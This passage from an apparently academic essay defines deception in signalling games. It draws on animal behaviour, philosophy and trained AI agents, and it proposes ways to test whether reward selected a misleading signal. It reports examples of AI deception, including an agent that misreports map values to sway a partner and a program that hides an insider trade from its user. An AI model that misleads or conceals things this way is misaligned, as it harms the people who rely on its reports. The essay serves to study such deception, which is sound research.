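The sender can still take the whole gain from communication. In the earlier example of the prosecutor and the judge, suppose the judge earns 1 for each correct verdict. With no information, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 per cent of the time. Under the prosecutor's best rule, the judge correctly convicts 30 per cent of defendants and correctly acquits 40 per cent, so the judge is still right 70 per cent of the time. The judge loses nothing compared with silence, even though the conviction rate rises from 0 to 60 per cent and half of the convictions are wrong.

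Research on agents that reason about one another offers another baseline, the decision that an agent able to infer the deception would make. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) measures a victim's cost as regret, which is the value of that decision minus the value of the victim's own. The male in the running example has no regret, because he already knows the sender's rule and still does best to go to the beach. A naive male who took the pooled M1 to mean "terrestrial" would go to dry land and average 5 instead of 8, so his regret would be 3. Regret is therefore useful for a receiver that is still in training, because it measures the loss that a better understanding of the sender could prevent, but it leaves out any other loss.

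*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) separates deception, which depends on how the audience interprets a message, from damage to the receiver, which depends on the consequences. It also gives conditions under which deception must be damaging. According to 陳's seminar note, *Brief introduction to "Lying and Deception in Games"* (2023), deception does damage if the sender could have given the receiver a higher payoff by not deceiving. In the mixed protocol, an amphibious female's honest alternative to M1 is M2, which also sends the male to the beach, so M1 does no damage. Only M3 would earn him 10, by convincing him that she is aquatic.

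### Why some definitions require a cost

Some biologists, including Marc Hauser, John Maynard Smith and David Harper, require a cost to the receiver. On Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, which Birch discusses, a signal always produces the same response, and that response usually benefits the receiver. Deception can occur if, in another circumstance, the response benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. M1 fits this description if the male's payoff is compared with what he would get by ignoring the signal, because he gains 8 with a terrestrial female and loses 2 with an amphibious one. It doesn't fit if his payoff is compared with what he would get with full information, because he then loses 2 with both.

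Biologists would like to define deception without saying that an animal's signal is false, because it is often unclear what the signal means. Birch explains that such a definition requires harm to the receiver because it might otherwise count any ambiguous signal that benefits both animals as deceptive. The pooled M1 from a terrestrial female is such a signal. She earns 10 and the male earns 8 when she sends it, whereas without it the pair would go to the water and both would earn 0. Yet it counts as misleading by Skyrms's test, because it raises the probability that she is amphibious.

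Requiring a cost excludes this case only if the baseline is silence. Skyrms's own baseline is full information, and against it the male loses 2, so the signal still counts as deceptive. A better test for misleading signals excludes the case without a cost condition, because the pooled M1 makes the male's probabilities more accurate. Much of the need for a cost condition therefore seems to come from how broad Skyrms's test is.

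Skyrms wasn't sure that deception requires a loss to the receiver. He wrote in a note that he did "not think that much hangs on the choice", and he suggested distinguishing weak deception from strong deception, which does require such a loss.

Artiga and Paternotte report that Michael Lachmann and Carl Bergstrom (2004) defined deception solely by the receiver's loss, so that a message is deceptive if it has a negative value of information for the receiver. If that value is an average over all the sender's uses of the message, the inequality above shows that it can't be negative for a receiver that has learned the sender's rule. If it is the value in a single state, M1 from an amphibious female has a value of −2 in both protocols, whether or not it misleads the male. McWhirter objects that the definition also counts errors that hurt the sender. For example, a bird that mistakes a shadow for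 a hawk and frightens the whole flock, including itself, off its food would count as a deceiver.

Nicholas Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao require false content as well as a benefit to the sender and harm to the receiver. As Birch describes their account, a signal's content is the list of states in which it leaves both agents above their baseline payoffs, which are what they earn if the receiver chooses the best act without a signal. Birch doesn't say whether the baseline is an average or the payoff in the actual state, but this determines whether an amphibious female's M1 is false. She earns 10 and the male earns 8, both above their averages of 4 and 6.7 without signals, so if the baseline is an average, M1 means "terrestrial or amphibious", which is true. If the baseline is the payoff in the actual state, the male's is the 10 he would earn by taking her to the water. M1 leaves him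 below that, so it means only "terrestrial" and is false. The average reading fits better with the opinion that Fallis and Lewis attribute to Shea and colleagues, that the pooled M1 is a case of withholding information.

### Deception that does no harm

Searcy and Nowicki don't require any cost. On their definition, deception occurs when

1. a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X
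3. X is not the case.

The definition was made for cases such as a false alarm, where fleeing would be appropriate if there were a predator. In the running example, however, the beach is not the appropriate response to any one type of female, if "appropriate" means best. The male should choose dry land for a terrestrial female and the water for an amphibious or aquatic one. The beach is best only when he is unsure whether she is terrestrial or amphibious. If M1 meant "terrestrial or amphibious", his response would be appropriate, but the message would be true. So the definition does not count the misleading M1 in the mixed protocol as deceptive, for reasons unrelated to cost.

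Fallis and Lewis give two arguments against requiring a cost to the receiver. First, people tell white lies to spare others embarrassment or upsetting news, and these are deception even though they benefit the person who hears them. Second, a cost to the receiver does not explain why the sender uses a misleading signal. A signal that gives the sender a payoff of 10 will spread whether the receiver's payoff is 8 or 80.

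The second argument is stronger for trained agents, because the sender's training depends only on the sender's reward. The receiver's loss matters instead for whether the receiver will learn to stop responding.

American securities law also distinguishes an untruth from the loss it causes. According to *Truth and Deception*, the regulator can penalise a company for a material misstatement without evidence that investors relied on it, but damages at trial typically require proof that the misstatement caused a loss.

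Field studies also provide some support. Artiga and Paternotte point out that a bird fooled by an insect that looks like a twig may lose almost nothing if other prey is abundant. They also cite Frans de Waal's account of Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, it seems natural to call it deception, although nobody knows whether Nikkie lost anything by holding back.

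Artiga and Paternotte go further and argue that deception can involve any combination of gains and losses. They borrow four categories from a study of human lies by Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy and adapt the names to biology. The first example in the table is from Birch, and Artiga and Paternotte invented the other three.

| Type | Deceiver | Receiver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | A fork-tailed drongo gives a false alarm, and meerkats abandon their prey to it |
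| Mutualistic | Gains | Gains | Tiny organisms move a dead ant to where a cow will eat it, then multiply inside the cow and help its digestion |
| Altruistic | Loses | Gains | An animal that spots a new kind of predator gives the alarm for another kind, which saves its group but draws attention to itself |
| Spiteful | Loses | Loses | An ant marks its queen with the scent of an intruder, at some cost to itself, and the workers kill her |

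Deception that helps the receiver is easier to find in humans than in other animals. Erat and Gneezy's experiment found that a fair number of people would tell a lie that cost them a little money and earned the receiver much more. Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal cases of mutualistic, altruistic or spiteful deception. They accept that looking for a gain to the sender and a loss to the receiver is a good way to find deception in the field, but they do not accept that the gain and loss belong in the definition.

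It is debatable how much invented cases prove. In the altruistic example, the alarm could now simply mean "one of two predators is near", in which case it deceives nobody. Artiga and Paternotte reply that the group's escape is better than standing still but is not suited to the new predator. Birch gives less weight to whether such cases sound like deception, because biologists may define a technical term as they like. He leaves receiver cost out of the definition because biologists would otherwise not look for similar behaviour that helps the receiver, and would call it something else if they found it.

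### A misleading call that saves fledglings

Birch's own example is the southern pied babbler, an African bird that lives in family groups. Adults make a purring call when they feed their young. By 14 days old, nestlings have learned to associate the call with food, and they beg when they hear it. Amanda Ridley and her colleagues found that nestlings respond more when they are hungry, and that they learn the association faster if researchers play recorded purrs whenever an adult brings food.

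Once the young have left the nest, adults also purr when they have no food. They do so in the minutes after an alarm call, and the fledglings come towards them and away from the predator. Birch counts a signal S in a state X as deceptive if

- S in X elicits some behaviour B from the receiver
- S elicits B not because B benefits receivers in X, but because B benefits them in some other state X′ and S makes X′ more probable
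- the sender uses S in X as part of a strategy
- selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that B brings in X.

The purr meets all four conditions. A fledgling approaches because adults who purr usually have food, not because it has learned to move away from predators. Adults regularly purr in this way, which helps their young relatives survive. None of the conditions requires the receiver to lose or the sender to gain.

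The case is certainly cooperative, but Birch isn't sure it is altruistic. Biological altruism requires a cost to the sender's lifetime reproduction, and help for one's own offspring doesn't normally count. The adult would have to be a group member other than the parent and run some risk by calling, perhaps by attracting the predator, but no one has measured that risk.

The babbler example also shows that an altruistic deceiver must know more than the receiver about how the receiver should act, and not just about the state. In an ordinary sender-receiver game, a receiver that knows the state chooses the act that is best for it, so a white lie, which would leave it better off than the truth, is impossible. A fledgling hasn't yet learned what to do about a predator, so the truth might not help it, whereas a false signal of food produces roughly the right movement. Birch suggests that this kind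 of deception is rare because the sender needs this extra knowledge, and he finds it hard to imagine it happening except between adults and their young.

An experimenter could easily train agents to produce a signal that misleads the receiver but benefits it. The experimenter could train a receiver to approach a signal that means food, stop training it, and then add a new state in which approaching the sender is the only way to escape a predator. A sender rewarded for the receiver's survival would learn to use the food signal in the new state. The receiver would be misled about food but would escape the predator, and both agents would get more reward than if the sender had stayed silent.

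### A fair compromise that still misleads

Martínez objects to talk of the receiver's expense for a different reason. He accepts that misleading a receiver for one's own benefit captures much of what people mean by deception, but he doesn't think one can tell from a single signal whether the sender is manipulating the receiver. This is because both agents care about the acts that follow from each state, and those acts depend on the whole protocol.

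He borrows his method from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with imperfect transmission. An engineer who compresses a recording decides how much each kind of error matters, then works out how much information the recording must keep. Martínez treats the sender as an encoder and the receiver as a decoder. Together they create a channel, which in his sense is the probability of each act in each state. For each agent, the distortion from an act in a given state is

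d = (highest payoff − actual payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff).

In the running example, both agents' payoffs run from 0 to 10, so d is 1 minus a tenth of the payoff. Taking an amphibious female to the beach has a distortion of 0 for her and 0.2 for the male. Since the agents want different things, the channel has to satisfy two measures at once. The rate it needs is

R(D_S, D_R) = min I(S; A),

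where the minimum is over all channels that keep the sender's average distortion to D_S or less and the receiver's to D_R or less. I(S; A) is the mutual information between states and acts, or how many bits the act reveals about the state on average.

Some pairs of targets are out of reach however much information the sender transmits. With an aquatic female, both agents want the water. With either of the other types, each visit to the beach that the male replaces with his own favourite place gains him 2 and costs her 8. The best achievable pairs therefore lie on a straight line, along which the female's distortion rises four times as fast as the male's falls. These are four points on it:

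| Point | Sender's distortion | Receiver's distortion | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the sender | 0 | 0.133 | 10 | 8.7 |
| Equal distortion | 0.107 | 0.107 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Halfway | 0.267 | 0.067 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Best for the receiver | 0.533 | 0 | 4.7 | 10 |

The pooled and mixed protocols are both at the sender's end of the line. They require a rate of 0.92 bits, the highest that any achievable pair of targets requires. Martínez concludes that any problem with the sender's favourite outcome isn't due to her transmitting too little information.

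For the halfway point, he gives this channel:

| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Terrestrial (S1)** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Amphibious (S2)** | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Aquatic (S3)** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest way to produce it is to use one signal for each act. After receiving the signal for the beach, the male assigns the female a probability of 0.7 of being terrestrial, 0.3 of being amphibious and 0 of being aquatic. When an amphibious female sends this signal, she lowers the probability he assigns to her true type from 0.33 to 0.3. She earns 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he earns 8 instead of 10. The signal is therefore deceptive on Skyrms's definition, and it benefits her at a cost to him, although the protocol as a whole divides the possible gains evenly. The male averages 9.3, which is more than he earns in either the pooled or the mixed protocol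 and well above the 6.7 he would earn by ignoring signals.

Martínez adds that a receiver can exert pressure too. In the equilibrium that is best for the male, he never goes to the beach, and the females have to accept it. He can't deceive them, because he sends no signals, but he controls which acts are available to them. Martínez argues that this control counts as manipulation if the females' signalling does.

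The example shows that a fair protocol can contain a misleading signal, but not that fairness requires one. Suppose each type of female has her own signal, and terrestrial and amphibious females also share a fourth. If both use the shared signal half the time, the average payoffs are again 7.3 and 9.3. After the shared signal, the male assigns the three types probabilities of (1/2, 1/2, 0), which is more accurate than his estimate with no signal, and the other signals identify the female's type exactly. This protocol is just as fair, and by the accuracy test it never misleads him. Its only disadvantage is that its acts carry 0.79 bits of information about the states, compared with 0.74 for Martínez's channel, and in cheap talk the extra information doesn't lower anyone's payoff. The objection is therefore more damaging to Skyrms's test, which would still count the shared signal as misleading,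 than to Fallis and Lewis's.

Training probably wouldn't preserve the fair channel either. An amphibious female earns 10 from the beach signal and 2 from the water signal, for an average of 4.4. The beach signal's advantage over that average is 5.6, so she would use it more and more. Martínez notes that only the two ends of the line are equilibria. If an experimenter found a stable protocol in the middle, something other than each agent's own reward would have to be keeping it there.

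*Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, a LessWrong essay replying to Martínez, accepts that a single signal in a shared code can be deceptive, a conclusion he finds awkward. It distinguishes a map made to reflect the parts of the world that matter for a decision from a map made to control someone else's decision. In its example, a public health agency advises people against buying face masks during a shortage so that doctors can have them. The advice may be a good solution if judged only by the link between states and acts, but it is dishonest as information about how to avoid disease.

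Readers of the essay said that the agency would lose credibility and so have less influence the next time, which a one-round game leaves out. They also said that deceivers depart from the normal use of a code. Most senders use it in a way that helps anyone who takes the signals at face value, and a few exploit the people who do. This is close to McWhirter's idea of misuse, and it explains how a receiver can gain from a code as a whole and still have a complaint about a particular sender. It doesn't apply to a single trained pair, because there are no other senders to establish a normal use.

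### How AI researchers have changed the condition

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapted Searcy and Nowicki's definition to AI systems that communicate with people in ordinary language. Their version also doesn't require a cost to the receiver, so an AI's white lies count as deception. They would rather know when an AI says something untrue, even if saying it helps the listener, and they expect that an AI can usually help people without deceiving them.

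Their main change is to let withholding a signal count as the signal in the first clause. Searcy and Nowicki had excluded withholding because researchers regard it as deceptive mostly when the animals cooperate, and many animal signals pass between rivals or prospective mates, which aren't expected to cooperate. Kenton and colleagues want an AI to cooperate with its user, so they think its silence can be deceptive.

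The AI can benefit from a higher reward or a lower loss in training. It can also benefit from progress towards a different goal it has acquired, which researchers would have to infer from its behaviour in situations unlike its training. Kenton and colleagues see an advantage over biology here, because designers choose and measure the training objective, whereas an animal's fitness is hard to measure.

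They considered a broader definition on which every unreliable signal is deceptive. A signal can be defined as reliable if the receiver does better on average by considering it than by ignoring it. They rejected the broader definition because it would count an informative statement as deceptive if it neither helped nor harmed the listener. A signal that is reliable in this sense can also deceive. In the mixed protocol, M1 is reliable because the male gains 5.8 on average by responding to it, but it misleads him whenever an amphibious female sends it.

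In emergent communication, the third clause is harder to apply than the benefit condition, because X can't be read directly from a learned signal as it can from a chatbot's English sentences. Counting withholding as deception also brings back the problem of a sender that has too few signals and so has to withhold something.

More recent work on AI agents also tends to use broad definitions. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language models playing the game *Among Us*, counts concealment and misleading phrasing as well as false claims as deception. It doesn't mention any loss to the receiver.

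Chelărescu instead looks for the loss in the population's total welfare, in a setting where agents can reward each other directly. In the game Harvest, agents collect apples that grow back only if enough are left nearby. Chelărescu imagines an agent that can give unlimited rewards. It rewards the others for exploring less and keeps most of the apples for itself.

Total welfare doesn't reliably measure what the other agents have lost. Suppose ten agents would each have collected 10 apples, but one of them gets the other nine to settle for 5 each and takes 55. The nine have lost half their apples, but the total is still 100. Under the population-welfare version, this would count as deception only if the total had also fallen.

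It can also count honesty as deception. In the running example, full disclosure gives the two agents a lower combined payoff than the mixed protocol, so a female who always revealed her type would establish an inferior equilibrium. Chelărescu also describes deception as convincing other agents that a sub-optimal strategy is in their best interest. This description is much closer to a receiver-cost criterion, and it counts the greedy agent in Harvest as deceptive even if the total stays at 100.

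An experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* shows the same difference on a small scale. The agent that misreported the values of cells on a map most often reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2, and rarely told extreme lies. These small changes were enough to change its partner's choice without making the reports implausible. If two cells worth 2 and 1 are left and the agent swaps their values in its report, a partner that believes the report will take the cell worth 1. The partner then gets 1 less than it would with an honest report and 0.5 less than it would get on average by choosing at random, while the two agents' total is still 3.

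## Deception without intention: what training selected the signal for

Definitions that leave out intention usually rely on the sender's gain to rule out accidents. Artiga and Paternotte deny that deception has to involve a gain or a loss, so they rule out accidents by asking why the misleading trait exists. On their definition, a state is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation and does cause it. The state can be a signal or part of a body. Some passion flowers, for example, look as if they have butterfly eggs on them, which keeps butterflies away.

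### Function as a reason for existing

According to the etiological theory, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. A screwdriver's function is to turn screws, even if nobody ever uses it, because somebody designed it for that purpose. In living things, natural selection takes the place of the designer's intention.

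The definition therefore covers both people and animals. A lie has the function of misleading because the liar intends it to mislead, while the *Photuris* flash has that function because earlier females caught food by using it to mislead males.

To show how this meets the error requirement, Artiga and Paternotte describe a tufted capuchin monkey that gives the alarm because it wrongly believes a predator is near. The call misinforms the group, but capuchins have it because it has carried information about predators often enough. Misinforming isn't its function, so the false alarm is an error. Low-ranking capuchins also give the alarm when they have seen no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. That use of the call exists because it misinforms, so it is deceptive.

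The definition can distinguish these two false alarms without mentioning benefit or harm, but only if the low-ranking monkeys' use of the call counts as a separate trait. If the trait is "giving the alarm", its function is to warn, and every false alarm is an error. For trained agents, the natural unit is one signal in one state, since the sender has a separate probability for each such pair.

The definition's scope also depends on how one measures misinformation. Birch objects that, on Skyrms's measure, it would count useful but ambiguous signals such as the pooled M1 as deceptive. But Artiga and Paternotte leave the measure open, and an accuracy score would exclude the pooled M1. Their original definition also covered states whose function is to stop a receiver from learning something, which would include the pooled M1 again. They dropped that clause in *Deception as mimicry*.

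### People who deceive without meaning to

Most philosophers still require intention in the human case. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, argues that they shouldn't, using an account of human deception that he first published in 2024. He distinguishes a behaviour's function from its result. A hognose snake that plays dead misleads predators, which is the function of the behaviour, and as a result they leave it alone. On his account, a behaviour M is deceptive in a context C when

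1. M has some result, F, in C
2. M produces F by misleading
3. the function of M in C is to mislead
4. M helps to mislead someone because it has that function.

Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, explains that the last two conditions alone are enough for deception. If the snake also fools a passing animal that would never have eaten it, that is still deception, although fooling such animals isn't why snakes play dead. Krstić includes the first two conditions to show that a deceiver can want the result without knowing about the function.

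Krstić's main example is women in Renaissance Venice who used belladonna, a poisonous plant, to widen their pupils because they thought wide pupils were beautiful. According to research he cites, people's pupils widen most when they look at someone who arouses them, and he infers that wide pupils attract because they suggest arousal. If so, belladonna worked by giving a false impression, which the women couldn't have intended because nobody knew about the effect. They were in the same position as a *Photuris* female, who flashes because flashing tends to bring food down to her.

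Krstić still doesn't count mistakes or accidents as deception, because neither has the function of misleading. If I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and tell you so, I mislead you by mistake. If my finger slips and I send you a sad face instead of a smiling one, I mislead you by accident.

Self-deception gives Krstić another reason to drop the requirement of intention. If self-deception had to be intentional, people would have to believe that something was false while making themselves believe it, and hide their plan from themselves while carrying it out. Some philosophers avoid these paradoxes by dividing the mind into parts that deceive one another, but then no single self deceives itself. Others say that self-deceivers merely reason badly because they want something to be true. Krstić replies that this turns self-deception into a mistake.

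On Krstić's account, people deceive themselves when a desire, emotion, interest or unconscious strategy leads them to behave in a way whose function is to mislead, and this behaviour misleads them. He applies this to an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Sid loves Roz, who refuses to date him, and decides that she is playing hard to get. Krstić says that Sid's rationalising has the function of misleading and that it misleads Sid himself.

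Krstić considers it fairly uncontroversial that rationalisations have this function, but he admits that other cases are less clear. For example, a man who ignores signs that his wife doesn't love him may only be reacting to stress. Krstić treats identifying a behaviour's function and defining deception as separate problems. Identifying the function is hard in people because most of the history that would settle it left no record, but an experimenter who trains agents can record the whole history.

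### How reward gives a signal its function

Artiga and Paternotte write about biology, but they allow functions to come from learning as well as from natural selection. The false alarms that Skyrms and Barrett simulated show how a misleading use could acquire its function. The receiver has already learned to flee from the alarm, because it was rewarded for fleeing when there was a predator. The sender then starts to be rewarded for getting food to itself.

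1. In a round with food and no predator, the sender happens to give the alarm.
2. The alarm makes a predator more probable from the receiver's standpoint, and the receiver flees.
3. The sender eats the food, which is more than it earns on average in that state.
4. The reward makes the sender more likely to give the alarm the next time there is food and no predator.

Suppose the sender chooses its signal by drawing a ball from an urn that starts with one ball for the alarm and one for silence. Each successful false alarm adds an alarm ball, while silence earns nothing and so adds no ball. After ten successful false alarms, the urn contains eleven alarm balls and one silence ball, so the sender gives a false alarm 92 per cent of the time. Ten of the alarm balls were added because the alarm misled the receiver, and the other was there from the start.

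A positive advantage shows that reward is reinforcing a use of the signal, but not which effect of the signal earned the reward. An amphibious female earns 10 by sending M1 in the mixed protocol, but she would earn the same in the pooled protocol, where M1 doesn't mislead the male. Misleading him earns her nothing extra, so reward can't have selected M1 for that effect. M1 is therefore not deceptive on the functional definition, although Fallis and Lewis count it as a clear case of deception.

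When the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor's signal "guilty" leads to a conviction only if it misleads the judge. If reward reinforced sending "guilty" in these cases, it did so because the signal misled the judge.

### Misleading uses that reward did not select

A network starts with random weights, so it uses some signals more than others before it has learned anything. Suppose an untrained sender uses signal M 60 per cent of the time in state A and 30 per cent of the time in state B, and the two states are equally likely. A receiver that has learned this rule assigns A a probability of 2/3 after M, so M misleads it when the state is B, even though reward played no part in the sender's use of M. An experimenter can identify such cases by saving the sender's initial weights and checking whether it uses M in state B more often after training than before.

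Exploration can also produce misleading signals. Some training methods make an agent choose at random in a small share of rounds so that it keeps trying alternatives. If that share is 5 per cent and there are two signals, an otherwise perfect sender sends the wrong one in 2.5 per cent of rounds. This happens even if the two agents share every reward and a wrong signal makes both lose the round. These errors stop when the experimenter turns off the random choices.

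A sender may also meet conditions that were absent from its training. A network that has learned to report red and green objects must still send something when it sees a blue one. If it sends the signal for red, the receiver ends up with the wrong colour, but this is an error, like the capuchin's mistaken alarm, because reward never reinforced that signal for blue objects. A sender that has learned to bluff one receiver may also bluff another that it has never met. This is closer to the hognose snake that fools a harmless passer-by, and by Krstić's reasoning it is deception, because the bluff already had the function of misleading.

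Language models raise the same problem. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model may repeat a common misconception because its training data make the false continuation likely. A policy that favours a false statement because it is expected to mislead can produce the same sentence. The definition in *AI Deception* depends only on a signal's systematic effects, which researchers can check without access to the training history. But a leftover from the initial weights can also mislead systematically and happen to benefit the sender, so the definition can't always exclude accidents.

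### A retraining test

When the training records are missing or hard to interpret, an experiment can help determine whether a signal meets the functional definition. The experimenter continues training a sender that uses a misleading signal, but pairs it with a receiver that already knows the state and so has no use for the signals. If the misleading use disappears, it had been sustained by its effect on the original receiver.

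Removing the reward does not by itself stop the sender from using the signal. In the urn example, an informed receiver would see that there was no predator and eat the food whatever the sender did. The sender would earn nothing from either signal, so its urn would stay at eleven balls to one and it would keep giving false alarms 92 per cent of the time. A softmax sender would not change either, because every signal's advantage would be zero.

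The experiment therefore needs something that wears away habits that reward doesn't maintain. Many training methods already include an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied choices. If the bonus has strength τ, the receiver's responses stay fixed and signal m earns u(m), the sender does best by using m with probability

π(m) = exp(u(m)/τ) / Σ exp(u(k)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the signals k. When every signal earns the same, this formula makes them all equally common. The table shows where four uses would end up if τ were 0.2. An alarm earns the sender 1 if it gets the food or if the receiver escapes a real predator.

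| Use of the signal | Before retraining | With the usual receiver | With an informed receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm when there is no predator | 92% | 99% | 50% |
| "Guilty" for an innocent defendant | 43% | 99% | 50% |
| M1 from an amphibious female, mixed protocol | 22% | 50% | 33% |
| Alarm when there is a predator | 92% | 99% | 50% |

None of the uses disappears when the receiver is informed. Each moves to the level of chance, which is a half with two signals and a third with three. The prosecutor's misleading signal even becomes more common, although it depends entirely on the judge's ignorance. Interpreting the result requires retraining a second copy of the sender with the usual receiver and the same bonus. If the use is more common in that copy than in the first, its effect on the receiver was supporting it.

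The true alarm gives the same result as the false one, because an honest signal also depends on its effect on the receiver. The test can therefore show that a signal persists because of its effect, but not that the effect is misleading. Showing that it misleads requires a separate measure, such as an accuracy score.

M1 also passes the test, even though its misleading effect earns the female nothing. One could detect this by giving the receiver only enough information to stop the signal from misleading it. A male who was told only whether the female was aquatic would still take an amphibious female to the beach, and she would still earn 10. By contrast, a judge who kept to the prior probability of guilt, 0.3, would acquit, so the prosecutor would earn nothing from an innocent defendant without misleading the judge.

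### New deceptions and short histories

The first false alarm has the same effect on the receiver as later ones, but on this definition it isn't deceptive, because no earlier success explains it. Artiga and Paternotte accept this, and imagine a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse an existing signal. McWhirter's definition counts this as deception from the start if the senders gain and the receivers lose. Artiga and Paternotte call it something like a collective error, because the misuse hasn't spread through its effect on receivers. A person's first lie does count as deception, because the intention behind it gives it a function immediately.

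This seems reasonable for the first false alarm in the urn example, which was a lucky draw. But it also means that of two senders with identical weights, one can count as deceptive and the other not, if the first learned to bluff through reward and the second happened to start with those weights. The retraining test can't distinguish them, because reward would sustain the bluff in both from then on, and the definition depends on what kept the signal in use in the past. Where the difference matters, the training records are needed to tell them apart.

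Deceivers and their victims may also adapt to each other so quickly that no deceptive trait lasts long enough to acquire a function. Artiga and Paternotte reply that a trait doesn't have to be stable or universal to be an adaptation. Only some male scorpion flies imitate females to obtain the insects that other males offer during courtship, but this behavior is widely accepted as an adaptation.

They also adopt Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory, which bases a trait's function on what has maintained it recently. Feathers, for example, could first serve to regulate temperature and later acquire the function of flight. They admit there may be no principled way to decide how recent the history must be. Training involves the same choice. Suppose reward reinforces a false alarm for 2,000 rounds, after which the receiver stops responding, and the sender keeps giving the alarm until round 10,000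 even though reward no longer reinforces it. If a new receiver then arrives and flees, the alarm is deceptive if the whole run counts, but a leftover if only the last 1,000 rounds do. Experimenters should choose the period before they look at the results.

### Did reward select the belief or the act?

The sender's reward depends on what the receiver does. The sender would get the food if the receiver fled for any reason, so perhaps training selected the alarm because it made the receiver flee, and misleading the receiver was only a side effect.

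Krstić answers by distinguishing function from result. He holds that a thing's function is the first effect in the chain that selection favoured. On this view, the heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of the blood is the result. If a behaviour secures someone's practical interests by misleading, its function is to mislead, because the misleading comes before the benefit in the chain. If the behaviour secures those interests directly, any false belief it causes is an accident or a mistake.

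This account of functions is disputed. Krstić himself cites a recent paper in which Artiga and two colleagues argue that some functions are more distant effects. Counting only the nearest effect would also mean that neither the flash nor the learned signal has the function of misleading, because the flash first acts on the male's eyes and the learned signal first changes the numbers that enter the receiver's network. It is more useful to ask whether the sender would still have earned the reward if the signal hadn't misled the receiver. The cases of the partly informed male and judge were meant to test this.

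To count the belladonna drops as deceptive, Krstić must also claim that wide pupils attract people because they suggest arousal. If onlookers liked wide pupils without taking them as a sign of anything, the drops made the wearer more attractive without misleading anyone.

Receivers modelled as urns are a harder case because nothing in them corresponds to a belief. The alarm urn contains balls for acts, not the probability of a predator given the alarm, which depends on how the sender uses the signal. Birch's definition doesn't require a belief, only that past success in another state led the receiver to perform the act, through "a process of natural selection or learning". The urn contains balls for fleeing because fleeing succeeded when there were predators, and the sender now exploits that response when there are none.

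His definition also excludes a case in which reward really does select only the act. Suppose an experimenter programs a receiver to flee whenever it gets signal 1, whatever that signal has meant in the past. A sender rewarded for getting the food will learn to send signal 1, but the receiver flees because it was programmed to, not because fleeing was rewarded in some other state. Something similar may happen in nature. Artiga and Paternotte mention parasites that act on the nervous systems of small crustaceans and make them swim near the surface, where predators are more likely to eat them.

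An experimenter can distinguish the switch from the false alarm by also showing the receiver that there is no predator. The programmed receiver will still flee from signal 1, and the sender will still get the food. A receiver that had learned to flee because the alarm indicated a likely predator would stay and eat once it had learned to use the new information.

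## Deception with intention: belief and intent read from behaviour

Under the functional definition, whether a signal is deceptive depends on the sender's past. A first false alarm never counts as deceptive, and two senders with identical weights can be classified differently. A definition based on intention avoids this because it depends on the sender's reason for acting now. But it is hard to say what it would mean for software to believe or intend something.

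### What intention adds

An honest mistake can mislead someone and still benefit the person who makes it. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, describe a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate. The umpire sincerely calls a ball in when it was out, so the player has a false belief, but the umpire hasn't deceived anyone. That would still be true if the umpire had bet on the match and won money because of the call.

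Defenders of a benefit condition can reply that such mistakes don't benefit the sender on average. But an average needs a series of similar cases, and someone who tells a single lie in a situation new to them has still deceived the listener.

Deception can succeed without benefiting the deceiver. Suppose a seller hides the damp in a house, and the buyer believes the house is dry but chooses another one nearer to work. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) cites Hal Ashton's requirements for definitions of intent in algorithms, one of which is that intent must not depend on success.

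Chance alone can also produce what looks like deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade. Biased coins could make this happen more often, but any benefit from concealment would still not be the reason the program conceals the trade.

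### The causal-game definition

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli start from the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. They define belief and intention by what agents do and would do, so applying the definition doesn't require finding mental states inside a machine. A fuller version, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, appeared at the NeurIPS conference the same year.

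Their definition applies to structural causal games, which are graphs of chance variables (such as the state), the agents' decisions and the agents' payoffs. Arrows show which variables affect which, and dotted arrows show what each agent sees when it decides. In cheap talk, one arrow runs from the state to the signal and another from the signal to the receiver's act, but only the state and the act have arrows to the payoffs.

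Their main example is a war game in which the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The sender knows which it is and either defends or retreats. The receiver sees only that choice, and then attacks or holds back. The table lists the sender's payoff first.

| | Receiver attacks | Receiver holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong sender defends** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Strong sender retreats** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
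| **Weak sender defends** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Weak sender retreats** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

The sender's choice also affects its payoff directly, so this isn't quite cheap talk. In one equilibrium, the sender always defends and the receiver attacks only if the sender retreats. A weak sender then earns 2 by defending and would earn 1 by retreating.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. Philosophers call the first condition acceptance. The receiver holds back, as it would if it knew the sender was strong, and it would have attacked had it known the sender was weak. It therefore believes the sender is strong, which is false when the sender is weak.

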